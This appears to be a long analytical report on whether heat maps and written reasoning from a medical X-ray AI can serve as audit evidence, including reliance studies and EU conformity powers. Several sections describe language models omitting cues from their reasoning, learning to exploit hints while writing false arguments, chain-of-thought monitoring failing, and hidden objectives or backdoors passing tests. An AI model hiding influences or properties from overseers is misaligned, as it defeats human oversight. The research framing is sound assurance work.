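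The image experiments were a harsh test because they treated single pixels as features, whereas a radiologist looks at regions. But the theorem also applies to groups of features. Attributions can still be useful, since they answer these questions perfectly if the model is linear, and a gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. But a provider who claims that a SHAP map shows what would happen if the image were slightly different needs further evidence.

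### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues offer a way out, which is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model directly. Suppose an assessor wants to know whether a pixel affects the score. The assessor changes the pixel at random n times, within a range δ, and raises an alarm if the score ever moves by more than a small amount ε. If the score cannot change faster than some rate L, the chance of catching a model that is sensitive to the pixel is at least

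1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, a range of 5% and a threshold of 1%, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries give 92%. The number grows exponentially with the number of pixels that can vary. For a watermark of ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough for a 90% chance. A model that reads 100 images a second would need less than four minutes.

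An assessor can often do better by using common sense about the product. To test whether the word "portable" at the edge of an image affects the pneumonia score, the assessor could take 1,000 X-rays with the word, replace it with plain background and compare the scores. If no score changes by more than 0.05, the assessor can be 95% confident that removing the word would change the score by more than that in fewer than 0.3% of similar images. The edited images look like ordinary X-rays without a label, so this test largely avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. A regulator could also make the test a requirement with a pass mark, which EASA has not done for its objective that explanations be valid.

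The answer covers only the word, and the model might still recognise portable machines by their blurrier images. Someone also has to suspect a cause before testing it, and heat maps are useful for finding possible causes. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanation highlighted words such as "Posting", which came from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. Anyone could confirm this by counting, without having to trust the explanation.

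### What certification experts and standards offer

In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts on explanation methods, certification or both. The experts described successes in using explanation methods for finding errors in models, checking a model's plausibility during development, and understanding data. Many used SHAP because it was easy to run, although they doubted its reliability. Almost all agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or at least not without user studies.

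The experts split over what this means for certification. Some expected explanation methods to play a minor part, either because accuracy thresholds and other rules already exist or because they thought the methods would never be robust enough. Others, especially those who had found errors with these methods, wanted them included as one small piece of evidence among many. In a later summary, *AI Certification*, Fresz, Brajovic and Huber concluded that explanation methods can reveal errors such as bias but cannot fully answer the question "Is this AI model safe to use?" The experts placed more hope in formal verification, methods that trace a model's internal computations, and models that are interpretable by construction.

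Fresz and colleagues recruited the experts through their own networks in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, so the interviews do not show how common these opinions are. The most useful point came from two experts, who said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but assume that the evidence itself is correct. This is usually reasonable for a brake test, but a heat map can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest and careful. Either the manufacturer must guarantee that the heat map is right, which is hardly possible today, or the certifier must examine how the manufacturer produced it. A provider with an interest in the outcome can also make explanations misleading, so assessors have reason to run their own tests.

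According to Fresz and colleagues, ISO 21448, which covers harm that road vehicles can cause without malfunctioning, recommends analysing whether a model bases its decisions on relevant data or on artefacts. They add that manufacturers can use such an analysis as a pass/fail criterion in their own validation.

The most detailed international document on explanations is ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), known as TS 6254. It describes what users, auditors, regulators and other groups want from explanations, and covers explainability from a system's design to its retirement. It classifies explanation methods by their properties, and has a section on evaluating the part of a system that produces explanations and an annex on concerns and limitations. An assessor could use it to ask whether the maker of the X-ray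 tool chose a method that suits doctors and knew the method's weaknesses.

No heading in TS 6254 mentions a pass mark or a minimum level of faithfulness, though the text under the headings may set one. The document is also not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. If a notified body wants a threshold for the X-ray tool's heat map, it will probably have to agree on one with the maker and state which question and test the threshold applies to.

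## Written reasoning of language models as audit evidence

An auditor may accept the X-ray tool's written rationale more readily than its heat map because the rationale resembles evidence auditors already know. Like a safety case, a language model's reasoning trace sets out reasons in order and ends in a conclusion. The trace also concerns one patient, which technical documentation never does, and a hospital can store it for almost nothing.

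Many researchers also treat a model's written reasoning as an explanation. Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* that most medical image models lack the "transparent, stepwise reasoning clinicians rely on", and released one that writes out its steps. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 medical AI papers treated written reasoning as a way to make a model interpretable.

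### Three claims about one text

Suppose the tool writes about Mrs Smith: "There is a cloudy area low in the right lung. The patient has a fever. Pneumonia is likely." A provider who submits this text as evidence could be making any of three claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The tool produced this text for this X-ray | A log that nobody has altered | The text may be false |
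| The text supports the answer | A reader with medical knowledge who can see the image and the patient record | The tool may have reached the answer another way |
| The text reports what caused the answer | An experiment on the model | The experimenter may have overlooked other causes |

To find out what caused a model's answer, someone has to change the input and see what happens to both the answer and the written reasoning, because neither a log nor careful reading can show the cause.

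### How a cue experiment works

Researchers usually do this by adding a cue that might sway the model. For the X-ray tool, the cue could be a referral note in which the family doctor suspects pneumonia. An assessor would proceed like this:

1. Run the tool on 1,000 patients without the note and count the scores above 0.8. Say there are 240.
2. Add the note to every patient's record and run the tool again. Now there are 300.
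3. Read the 300 rationales and count those that give the note as a reason. Say there are 15.

At least 60 of the 300 high scores depended on the note, but only 15 rationales mention it as a reason, so at least 45 leave out something that helped cause the score. It may be right for the tool to use the note, but the hospital doctor has probably read it too and would mistake the score for independent confirmation, even though the score partly repeats the family doctor's opinion.

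Turpin and colleagues made this design well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always (A). *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) credits them with the foundational demonstration for modern language models, in which the cues shifted the answers significantly but the written reasoning did not mention them.

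Anthropic repeated the experiment in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using models that write long reasoning traces before they answer. It added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. For a group of more troubling hints, including one that offered the answer through unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

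Anthropic acknowledged that hints of this kind are contrived. Problems also occur without them, though apparently less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for illogical shortcuts that models took without acknowledging them. Human checkers confirmed such shortcuts on 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 5 of 114 when the same model used extended reasoning, and on 2 of 172 for DeepSeek R1. A careful reader can catch an illogical step in the written reasoning, but not a hint that the reasoning never mentions.

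### Measurements from 2026

Newer experiments show that how often models acknowledge a hint depends heavily on whether one reads their thinking text or their visible answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). In 55.4% of these cases, the model acknowledged the hint in its thinking text but not in its visible answer. In 11.8%, it acknowledged the hint in neither. About a third of the visible answers mentioned the hint.

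These thinking texts did much better than the traces in Anthropic's experiment. But the models, the hints and the definition of a mention all differed, so the figures do not show that models have improved. The gap between thinking text and visible answer matters more for the X-ray tool. If its maker hides the trace and shows doctors only a summary, an assessor who tests only the trace will overestimate how much the doctors learn.

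How a cue reaches the model also affects whether its written reasoning shows the cue's influence. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 open-weight models on contested questions, adding cues about what the user would like to hear. Some cues were in the user's message, and others came back from a tool, such as an email search. For every model, the written reasoning less often included the decision to tailor the answer when the cue came through a tool. The decision also appeared less often when the preference was implicit in raw emails or notes than when a summary stated it. Tailoring without recording it was 3 to 21 percentage points more common with cues from tools.

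Asking the models to name the source of each piece of information did not reliably help. The difference between the two channels shrank for seven models and grew for four, and in some cases it shrank because the models more often tailored their answers to the user's own message without disclosing it. Gema and colleagues used an AI judge to read the traces, and a second judge gave higher disclosure rates for every model, so the comparisons are more reliable than the absolute rates.

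Their questions were about politics and ethics, not medicine, but an X-ray tool that fetches the referral note from the hospital's record system would receive it in the way that led to the least disclosure. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and Mahanta, 2026) reports that Moll and colleagues gave models that read chest X-rays a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image, and found that cues in text changed the explanations more than cues in the image.

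### When the model needs the written steps

Some researchers think these experiments make traces look worse than they are. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a missing mention of the hint does not by itself prove that a trace is unfaithful. The trace may be true but incomplete, as any summary must be. This is a fair point about omissions, but it does not cover false statements. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* cites models that wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" and used the hint anyway.

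*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, suggests thinking of a model's reasoning trace as a scratchpad. Someone multiplying two long numbers on paper writes down the intermediate results because they need them, so those results are good evidence of how they got the answer. Similarly, a trace should reveal more about how the model reached its answer when the problem is too hard for it to solve without writing.

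Emmons and colleagues tested this idea on Google's Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot extended the test in 2026 to 11 models from six families. Simple hints stated the answer, while complex hints required a calculation. For example, a complex hint might give the answer as the letter (X + D) mod 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. This points to C, because 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves 2 when divided by 4. Models followed simple hints without saying so 3 to 38 percentage points more often than they chose the same wrong answer without a hint. For complex hints, the increase was at most 5 points, and models that followed them wrote out the calculation.

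Dhoot could not tell whether the models ignored complex hints because they were unable to decode them or because they were less inclined to use them. He also found that models often disclosed hints they could have decoded without writing anything. That is encouraging, but a model that discloses hints out of habit can stop more easily than one that has to write in order to decode them.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) supports the scratchpad view with a different kind of evidence, a count of how many written steps affect the answer. In 58 of 100 examples, a cue changed the model's answer to the one the cue suggested, and with that shortcut available, far fewer of the written steps affected the answer.

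Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found an important exception. They asked models to choose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient, and kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of the right answer without written steps. They then deleted one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 traces with and without it. If p₁ is the share of right answers with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then at least

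(p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the right answers depended on the fact, by the same reasoning as with the referral note. For Qwen3-8B, a small model, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the right answers and a field about thyroxine, a thyroid hormone, at least 24%. The traces almost never gave either as a reason.

Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex affected the answer only at the end, after the model had written out its reasoning. They kept a trace written without the fact and inserted the fact just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for thyroxine. Most of the influence therefore ran through the written steps, although the steps did not name it.

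The two sets of results are compatible. Dhoot's complex hints took several steps to work out, while a patient's sex takes none and can influence a long diagnosis without being mentioned. Bürger and colleagues suggest that traces will become reliable for influences that take enough consecutive steps to process. Their largest model had 31 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. For now, a trace seems to be decent evidence about calculations but poor evidence about biases, which are often what assessors most want to find.

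### Editing the model's own reasoning

Other researchers change the trace instead of the question. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted hints into the traces of three models, and an element that had appeared in over 99% of answers became 73 to 92 percentage points less common. Bhowal and Mahanta changed one clinical detail, such as the size of a mass, in the reasoning of two medical models that read images, then checked whether the answer changed to match. When the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, the answer followed it in 73.5% of eligible cases for one model and 61.6% for the other. When the same text was presented as outside evidence, the figures were 33.3% and 55.9%, so an assessor needs to know which method a provider used. Changes between left and right had the least effect in both models, so a rationale that names the right lung is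 weaker evidence that the answer depended on that detail.

These edits show that the answer depends on the written reasoning, but not why the model wrote it. Suppose the metal letter in the corner of Mrs Smith's X-ray led the model to write "cloudy area low in the right lung", and that sentence led it to a score of 0.83. Deleting the sentence would lower the score, and the provider could present this as proof that the reasoning was real, even though the reasoning leaves out the letter.

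### How training changes the traces

Anthropic trained Claude to make better use of its written reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems, hoping that this would also make the reasoning more faithful. The share of hints that Claude mentioned rose at first, by a relative 63% on one test and 41% on another, then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so over 99% of the time, but in most settings they mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time, and they often wrote false arguments for the wrong answer.

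Training can also make a model's text depend less on the image. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist gave medical models real, blank and shuffled images and counted how often a model described visual details even though its answer did not depend on the image. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a post about the same study, reports that training with automatic rewards for right answers raised accuracy but made the models use the image less.

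Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026) had more success in *CheXthought*, where they trained a model on reasoning that radiologists had spoken aloud while reading chest X-rays. When the researchers blacked out the part of the image that showed a disease, the original model still reported the disease in 19.6% of cases and the retrained one in 6%. Adding data on where the radiologists looked brought no significant further improvement and did not make the model's heat maps more like the radiologists' attention. The training made the text depend more on the image, but these results do not show that the model now reasons as the text describes.

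Retraining the X-ray tool could therefore change how faithful its rationales are, even if its accuracy stays the same. A provider that relies on the rationales as evidence should repeat the cue experiment for every version.

### Checking the X-ray tool's rationale

An assessor should first ask how the maker built the tool. If a separate language model writes the rationale after another model has computed the score, the text played no part in the score and the argument about necessary steps does not apply. If one model does both, the assessor can have it give a score without writing a rationale first. Ordinary image networks detect pneumonia without producing text, so the score for a clear case will probably change little.

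The assessor can then go through the rationale sentence by sentence. For sentences about the image, the assessor can use as a guide the work of Sharma and colleagues, who measured how far radiologists agree about each finding on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

| Sentence in the rationale | What to check it against | How firm the check is |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient has a fever of 38.9 °C." | The version of the patient record that the tool read | Firm |
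| "The heart is not enlarged." | The image | Fairly firm (agreement of 0.89 on enlarged hearts) |
| "There is a cloudy area low in the right lung." | The image | Moderate (0.44 on cloudy areas) |
| "This suggests pneumonia." | The image, the record and later tests | Weak from the image alone (0.30 on pneumonia) |
| "The score is high mainly because of the cloudy area." | The model, by covering the area and running it again | Depends on what covers the area |
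| "The referral note did not affect the score." | The model, by removing the note and running it again | Firm for this note, if the tool is repeatable |

The first four sentences are about Mrs Smith, and a doctor can check most of what they state. This is worth doing because fluent text is often wrong about the image. Three radiologists who did not know the source of each text rated GPT 5.2 at 3.79 out of 5 for locating findings correctly, compared with 4.88 for human readers. If Mrs Smith's X-ray shows an enlarged heart, a radiologist can refute the second sentence by looking at it, and might consider heart failure before ordering antibiotics. Providers can make such checks easier by marking the relevant region of the image for each sentence, as Le-Duc, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did for 12,000 medical images in *S-Chain*.

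A model can describe the image correctly by guessing. Sharma and colleagues asked four models to interpret a chest X-ray without giving them one, and all four reported disease every time. When the researchers blacked out the diseased area, the medical model MedGemma 1.5 still reported pneumonia in 71.4% of the pneumonia cases. An assessor can run both tests on the X-ray tool without knowing how it works internally.

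The last two sentences in the table are claims about the tool, and a doctor on the ward cannot check them. Some such claims are easy to miss. "Pneumonia is likely because there is a cloudy area" could give a medical reason, which a radiologist can judge, or a cause of the tool's output, which needs an experiment to check. The maker could word the rationale so that it only describes findings. If the maker wants to keep sentences about what caused the score, it should submit the experiments behind them and list the cues it tested.

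## Whether explanations help the people who must check the output

Even if the maker of the X-ray tool shows that its heat map and rationale are faithful, doctors may not make better decisions with them. An explanation is useful if people who see it accept more of the tool's correct outputs and reject more of its wrong ones than people who see the output alone. Rejecting a correct output is called underreliance, and accepting a wrong one is called overreliance. Automation bias, a common cause of overreliance, can make a doctor follow a false alarm or stop looking for pneumonia because the tool raised no alarm.

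### Trust and satisfaction

Developers often measure something easier than whether explanations help people catch errors. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes software that detects irregular heartbeats and explains its results with SHAP and a language model. Eleven of 12 cardiologists surveyed agreed that its reports increase trust. The paper calls this strong validation of the explanations, though it adds that the survey was not a prospective clinical validation. The cardiologists only rated statements about the reports, so the survey did not show whether they would have noticed a wrong result.

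Ratings can also miss real differences. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists AI advice in three formats. The radiologists rated all three about equally helpful, but those who received one particular format made clearly better diagnoses. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers stop trying to raise trust in general and instead aim for clinicians to accept AI advice only when trust is warranted.

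### A test with right and wrong outputs

To test the heat map, an assessor needs X-rays with reliable diagnoses, including some that the tool gets wrong. The participants should be doctors like those who will use the tool, with about as little time per patient as they have on the ward. The assessor assigns them at random to three groups:

- doctors who see only the X-ray
- doctors who see the X-ray and the score
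- doctors who see the X-ray, the score and the heat map

To measure the effect of a heat map, a study can compare people who see the software's output with the heat map to people who see the output without it. Imagen's study of its wrist software had no group that saw the output without the heat map.

A fourth group could be shown scrambled heat maps. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* used this control for software that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the contributions among the patient's features without telling the doctors. If doctors do just as well with scrambled explanations, the content of the real ones isn't helping them.

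A study of whether explanations help people check an AI's output must include wrong outputs. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its participants saw only correct advice. In such a study, anything that persuades people to agree with the AI will improve their accuracy, even an explanation that contains no information.

Many studies use lay people or very simple tasks. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* attributes this largely to the cost of testing experts on real tasks.

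### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Suppose the tool classifies 1,000 patients as having pneumonia or not, and is right about 800 of them. Doctors either accept its answer or reject it and conclude the opposite.

| | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 600 of 800 (75%) | 680 of 800 (85%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
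| All outputs accepted | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Correct decisions | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 760 of 1,000 (76%) |

With the heat map, doctors accepted the tool's outputs ten points more often whether the outputs were right or wrong, so it did not help them tell the two apart. Their accuracy rose by six points only because the tool is usually right, though the maker could report the rise as a success. If the tool were right for only 40% of some group, such as patients X-rayed on portable machines, the same acceptance rates would lower the doctors' accuracy from 60% to 58%.

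Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found almost this pattern in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the overall advice accepted it 67.8% of the time when it was right and 56.2% of the time when it was wrong. For people who also saw written explanations and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, those figures were 77.4% and 64.6%. This second group's accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 61.8% for the first, but either group would have reached 75% by always following the AI.

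The separate verdicts were persuasive when they agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Written explanations alone raised accuracy by about three points, mainly because people accepted more right answers. There was no sign that people rejected more wrong ones.

### The Jabbour trial

Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the best-known medical test of this kind in JAMA in 2023. It closely resembles Mrs Smith's case. The Hospitalist reported that 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each clinician read nine case descriptions with chest X-rays. The first two came without AI, the next six with AI predictions, and the last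 with advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

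| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm from the biased models. Clinicians mostly erred by diagnosing diseases that the patients did not have.

The heat maps were not misleading either. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, they highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, well outside the lungs. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and ignore the predictions. But a busy clinician may see only highlighted bones, and still has to work out that the model is estimating age and that its answer is therefore worthless.

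The trial was a web survey, its participants were younger than average, and none took part as imaging specialists. Radiologists might have understood the maps better, but the hospital's tool is also for doctors who treat patients, so the result is directly relevant to it.

### Trials in which explanations helped

Spitzer and colleagues had more encouraging results with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group had no AI. The others had a diagnosis from GPT-4 with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy with the step-by-step reasoning was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI, and 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis.

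Part of this gain came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not. The benefit remained when the researchers corrected for this statistically, but it was not significant when they kept only the cases on which all three formats were equally right or wrong. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, much like those who saw only the diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five followed the first suggestion in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong, possibly because a list that looks complete discourages doctors from considering anything else.

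Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, tested software that names the features dermatologists use to distinguish melanomas from moles and marks them on the image. The balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with the prediction alone to 82.7% with the explanation. But they all saw the images with the prediction alone first, so familiarity may account for some of the gain.

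In both trials, specialists received statements that they could check against the image using their own knowledge. This may be why these explanations helped more than the Michigan heat maps, but the comparison is not fair because neither trial included a deliberately biased model. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a trial with 35 neurosurgeons whose results are consistent with this interpretation. Their accuracy on brain scans rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when they also saw heat maps, but the additional gain from the heat maps was not statistically significant.

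An explanation that doctors can check may still persuade them of something false. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases, first alone and then with an AI answer that cited medical sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician was initially right and the AI was wrong, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the citations supported the AI, and in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. These numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a hospital should be wary of treating a citation as proof that someone has checked the answer.

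### What the reviews found

Reviews of experiments have found mixed results. Jackson and colleagues found 13 medical studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that explanations had no significant effect.

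The same team reached a different result in a newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), for which AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data. It covered 420 papers on generative AI and found that AI improved human performance more when it gave an explanation. This is an association between studies, which may have differed in other ways. The analysis also compares people who have AI with people who do not, so, as with the 1,000 X-rays, a mostly accurate AI will raise people's accuracy if they merely agree with it more often when it gives an explanation. In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI still did worse on average than the better of the people alone and the AI alone.

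Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offer a possible reason for the mixed results. They re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and recorded which experiments gave participants the right answer after each case. When people had explanations but no such feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of human or AI alone. When they had both, they did 0.30 better, although that estimate was uncertain and came from only 24 of the 370 results. This is plausible because feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany mistakes. However, none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the idea still needs a direct test.

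### From usability tests to a pass mark

Assessors already accept tests of people using products. IEC 62366-1, the usability standard for medical devices, requires makers to identify errors in use that could cause harm and to test the finished interface with representative users. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each user group. EU and US aviation rules require companies to show that crews can use flight-deck equipment safely, which they do by testing it with pilots in mock-ups, simulators and aircraft. An assessor could add wrong AI outputs to either kind of test.

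The test would need more participants, though. If a confusing button misleads 20% of users, the chance that it misleads at least one of 15 participants is about 96% (1 − 0.8^15), so a small test will usually reveal the problem. Measuring a change in judgement takes more data. If a heat map reduces the acceptance of wrong outputs from 50% to 40%, a study needs nearly 400 decisions about wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Twenty doctors per group could supply these by judging 20 wrong outputs each. If a fifth of the outputs were wrong, each doctor would have to read 100 X-rays, which would take more than three hours at two minutes per X-ray. The study would actually need somewhat more decisions, because decisions by the same doctor tend to be similar. Such a study would be expensive but feasible for a product that many hospitals will use.

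A pass mark for the X-ray tool might then require that, compared with the score alone, the heat map

- reduces the acceptance of wrong outputs by at least five percentage points
- reduces the acceptance of right outputs by no more than two points
- does not increase the acceptance of wrong outputs in groups where the tool is known to be weak, such as patients X-rayed on portable machines.

These figures are only illustrations. The actual figures should depend on the harm from a missed pneumonia and from unnecessary antibiotics, and the assessor should apply them to confidence intervals rather than averages. If the maker presents the heat map as a convenience rather than a protection against errors, showing that the map does not make overreliance worse might be enough. The biased-model results in the Jabbour trial suggest that even a heat map that shows what the model relies on could fail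 the first condition.

No regulator appears to have set a pass mark of this kind. Article 14 of the AI Act, EASA's attributes of explanations and the FDA's guidance on decision-support software don't include one. The FDA's reader studies come closest, but they usually test the whole product. A single threshold for all products would make little sense. Regulators could instead require makers to measure and declare both acceptance rates, with and without the explanation, as the AI Act already requires for accuracy.

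### Whether the results apply on the ward

A web survey may be weak evidence of how doctors behave with real patients. Jackson and colleagues found that only 2 of their 45 studies took place in real clinics, and Vaccaro and colleagues gave a similar warning about the experiments in their 2024 review. Berger and colleagues add that the typical experiment had one session, about 30 cases, no practice and no feedback. Doctors who use a tool for months might learn when to distrust it.

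They might, but hospitals often give poor feedback. By the time a specialist finds that a patient had heart failure, the doctor who accepted the score may have moved to another ward. Other differences could make laboratory results too optimistic. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment, people had to look at each car for at least 20 seconds, and a quarter of the AI's answers were wrong. A doctor with a full waiting room and a tool that errs on one patient in 20 may well check less carefully. The objection also applies to the favourable trials, so a maker cannot use it to dismiss the Michigan results and then cite the dermatologists' results as proof.

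A hospital could find out whether the heat map helps its own doctors by showing it for a random half of patients, recording what the doctors decide and comparing their decisions with the final diagnoses. Withholding the map for the other half would be easy to justify, since nobody knows whether it helps. If the system assessed 50 patients a day and was wrong about 10% of them, the hospital would need a little over five months to collect 400 wrong outputs with the heat map and 400 without it.

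## What assessors may inspect, and who pays them

A hospital can compare patients with and without the heat map without knowing how the tool works internally. To check whether the heat map is faithful, an assessor often needs more, such as the model's weights, which the maker may regard as its most valuable trade secret. Much of what an assessor can verify therefore depends on what the maker must disclose, and the maker is usually also the one paying the assessor.

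### Four levels of access

| What the assessor receives | Claims about accuracy | Claims about process | Claims about explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only: scores, heat maps and rationales for X-rays the assessor submits | Measure sensitivity on new images | None | Edit the image or the patient record and see whether the score changes as the explanation implies |
| Documents: technical documentation, test reports, logs, interviews | Check how the maker arrived at its figure | Check that procedures exist and that staff followed them | Find out which method and baseline the maker chose, and what it tested |
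| Partial internals: gradients, or some activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer) | Search efficiently for images that fool the model | Check some of the documentation against the model | Recompute a gradient map and compare it with the one doctors see |
| Full weights and activations, ideally with the training data | Rerun any test on the assessor's own computers | Check whether the described training produces a similar model | Randomise the weights, or retrain a copy with a planted cause |

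An assessor who sees only a model's outputs can still test how it responds to changed inputs, for example by removing the word "portable" from 1,000 X-rays, or by adding a referral note and counting how many rationales mention it. Documents provide other evidence, such as the model's intended use. Without them, an assessor who had all the weights could measure the model's errors on children but might not know that the maker had intended it only for adults.

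### What a notified body may demand

*Annex VII* of the AI Act, which the European Commission has published online, lists a notified body's powers in points 4.3 to 4.5. Under point 4.3, the body examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it also gets full access to the training, validation and test data, but only as far as its task requires. Under point 4.4, it may ask the provider for more evidence or more tests, and if it isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself.

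Under point 4.5, the body can see the trained model and its parameters only if it needs them to assess conformity, and only after all other reasonable means "have been exhausted and have proven to be insufficient". The body must give reasons for its request, and trade secret law still applies.

Suppose a notified body doubts the X-ray tool's heat map. The documentation includes no test with random weights, so the body asks the maker to run one, and the maker reports that the heat maps changed as they should. The body can then demand the model's weights only if it can explain why this report is not enough. General distrust would hardly count as a reason, but the body would have a stronger case if its own tests contradicted the report. For example, it might find that removing the word "portable" often lowers the score by 0.2, although the heat maps never highlight the word.

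The order of these powers protects the maker's secrets but makes explanations harder to check. The body can use the training data to count how often a metal letter in the corner coincides with pneumonia. That count shows that the model could have learned the association, but not whether it did.

None of these powers applies to a recruitment tool, which goes through internal control.

### Bounded claims and hidden properties

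The maker of the X-ray tool might claim that it finds at least 90% of pneumonias in adults, and an assessor can test that with a few thousand X-rays. The maker might also claim that no secret mark on an image can push the score above 0.8. Testing the tool on 10,000 ordinary X-rays would not verify this second claim, because someone who tampered with the training data could have taught the network to respond to a mark that none of those X-rays contain.

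Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that testing a model's outputs can show that it has some capability, or that its bias and robustness stay within stated limits, but not that it has no hidden objective or does not deceive. They argue that regulators increasingly need evidence for the second kind of claim but rely on tests suited to the first. A model that hides a property during testing produces the same results as a model that never had it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way until 2015, when regulators exposed software that recognised a test and cleaned the exhaust properly only while the test lasted.

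Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden fault. If the fault would appear in 1% of tests, a faulty model has a probability of 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, of passing 1,000 tests. If the model passes them all, the assessor can lower the estimate to about 1 in 200,000. But if a faulty model behaves perfectly whenever someone tests it, it is as likely to pass as a sound one, so the estimate stays at 10% after any number of tests.

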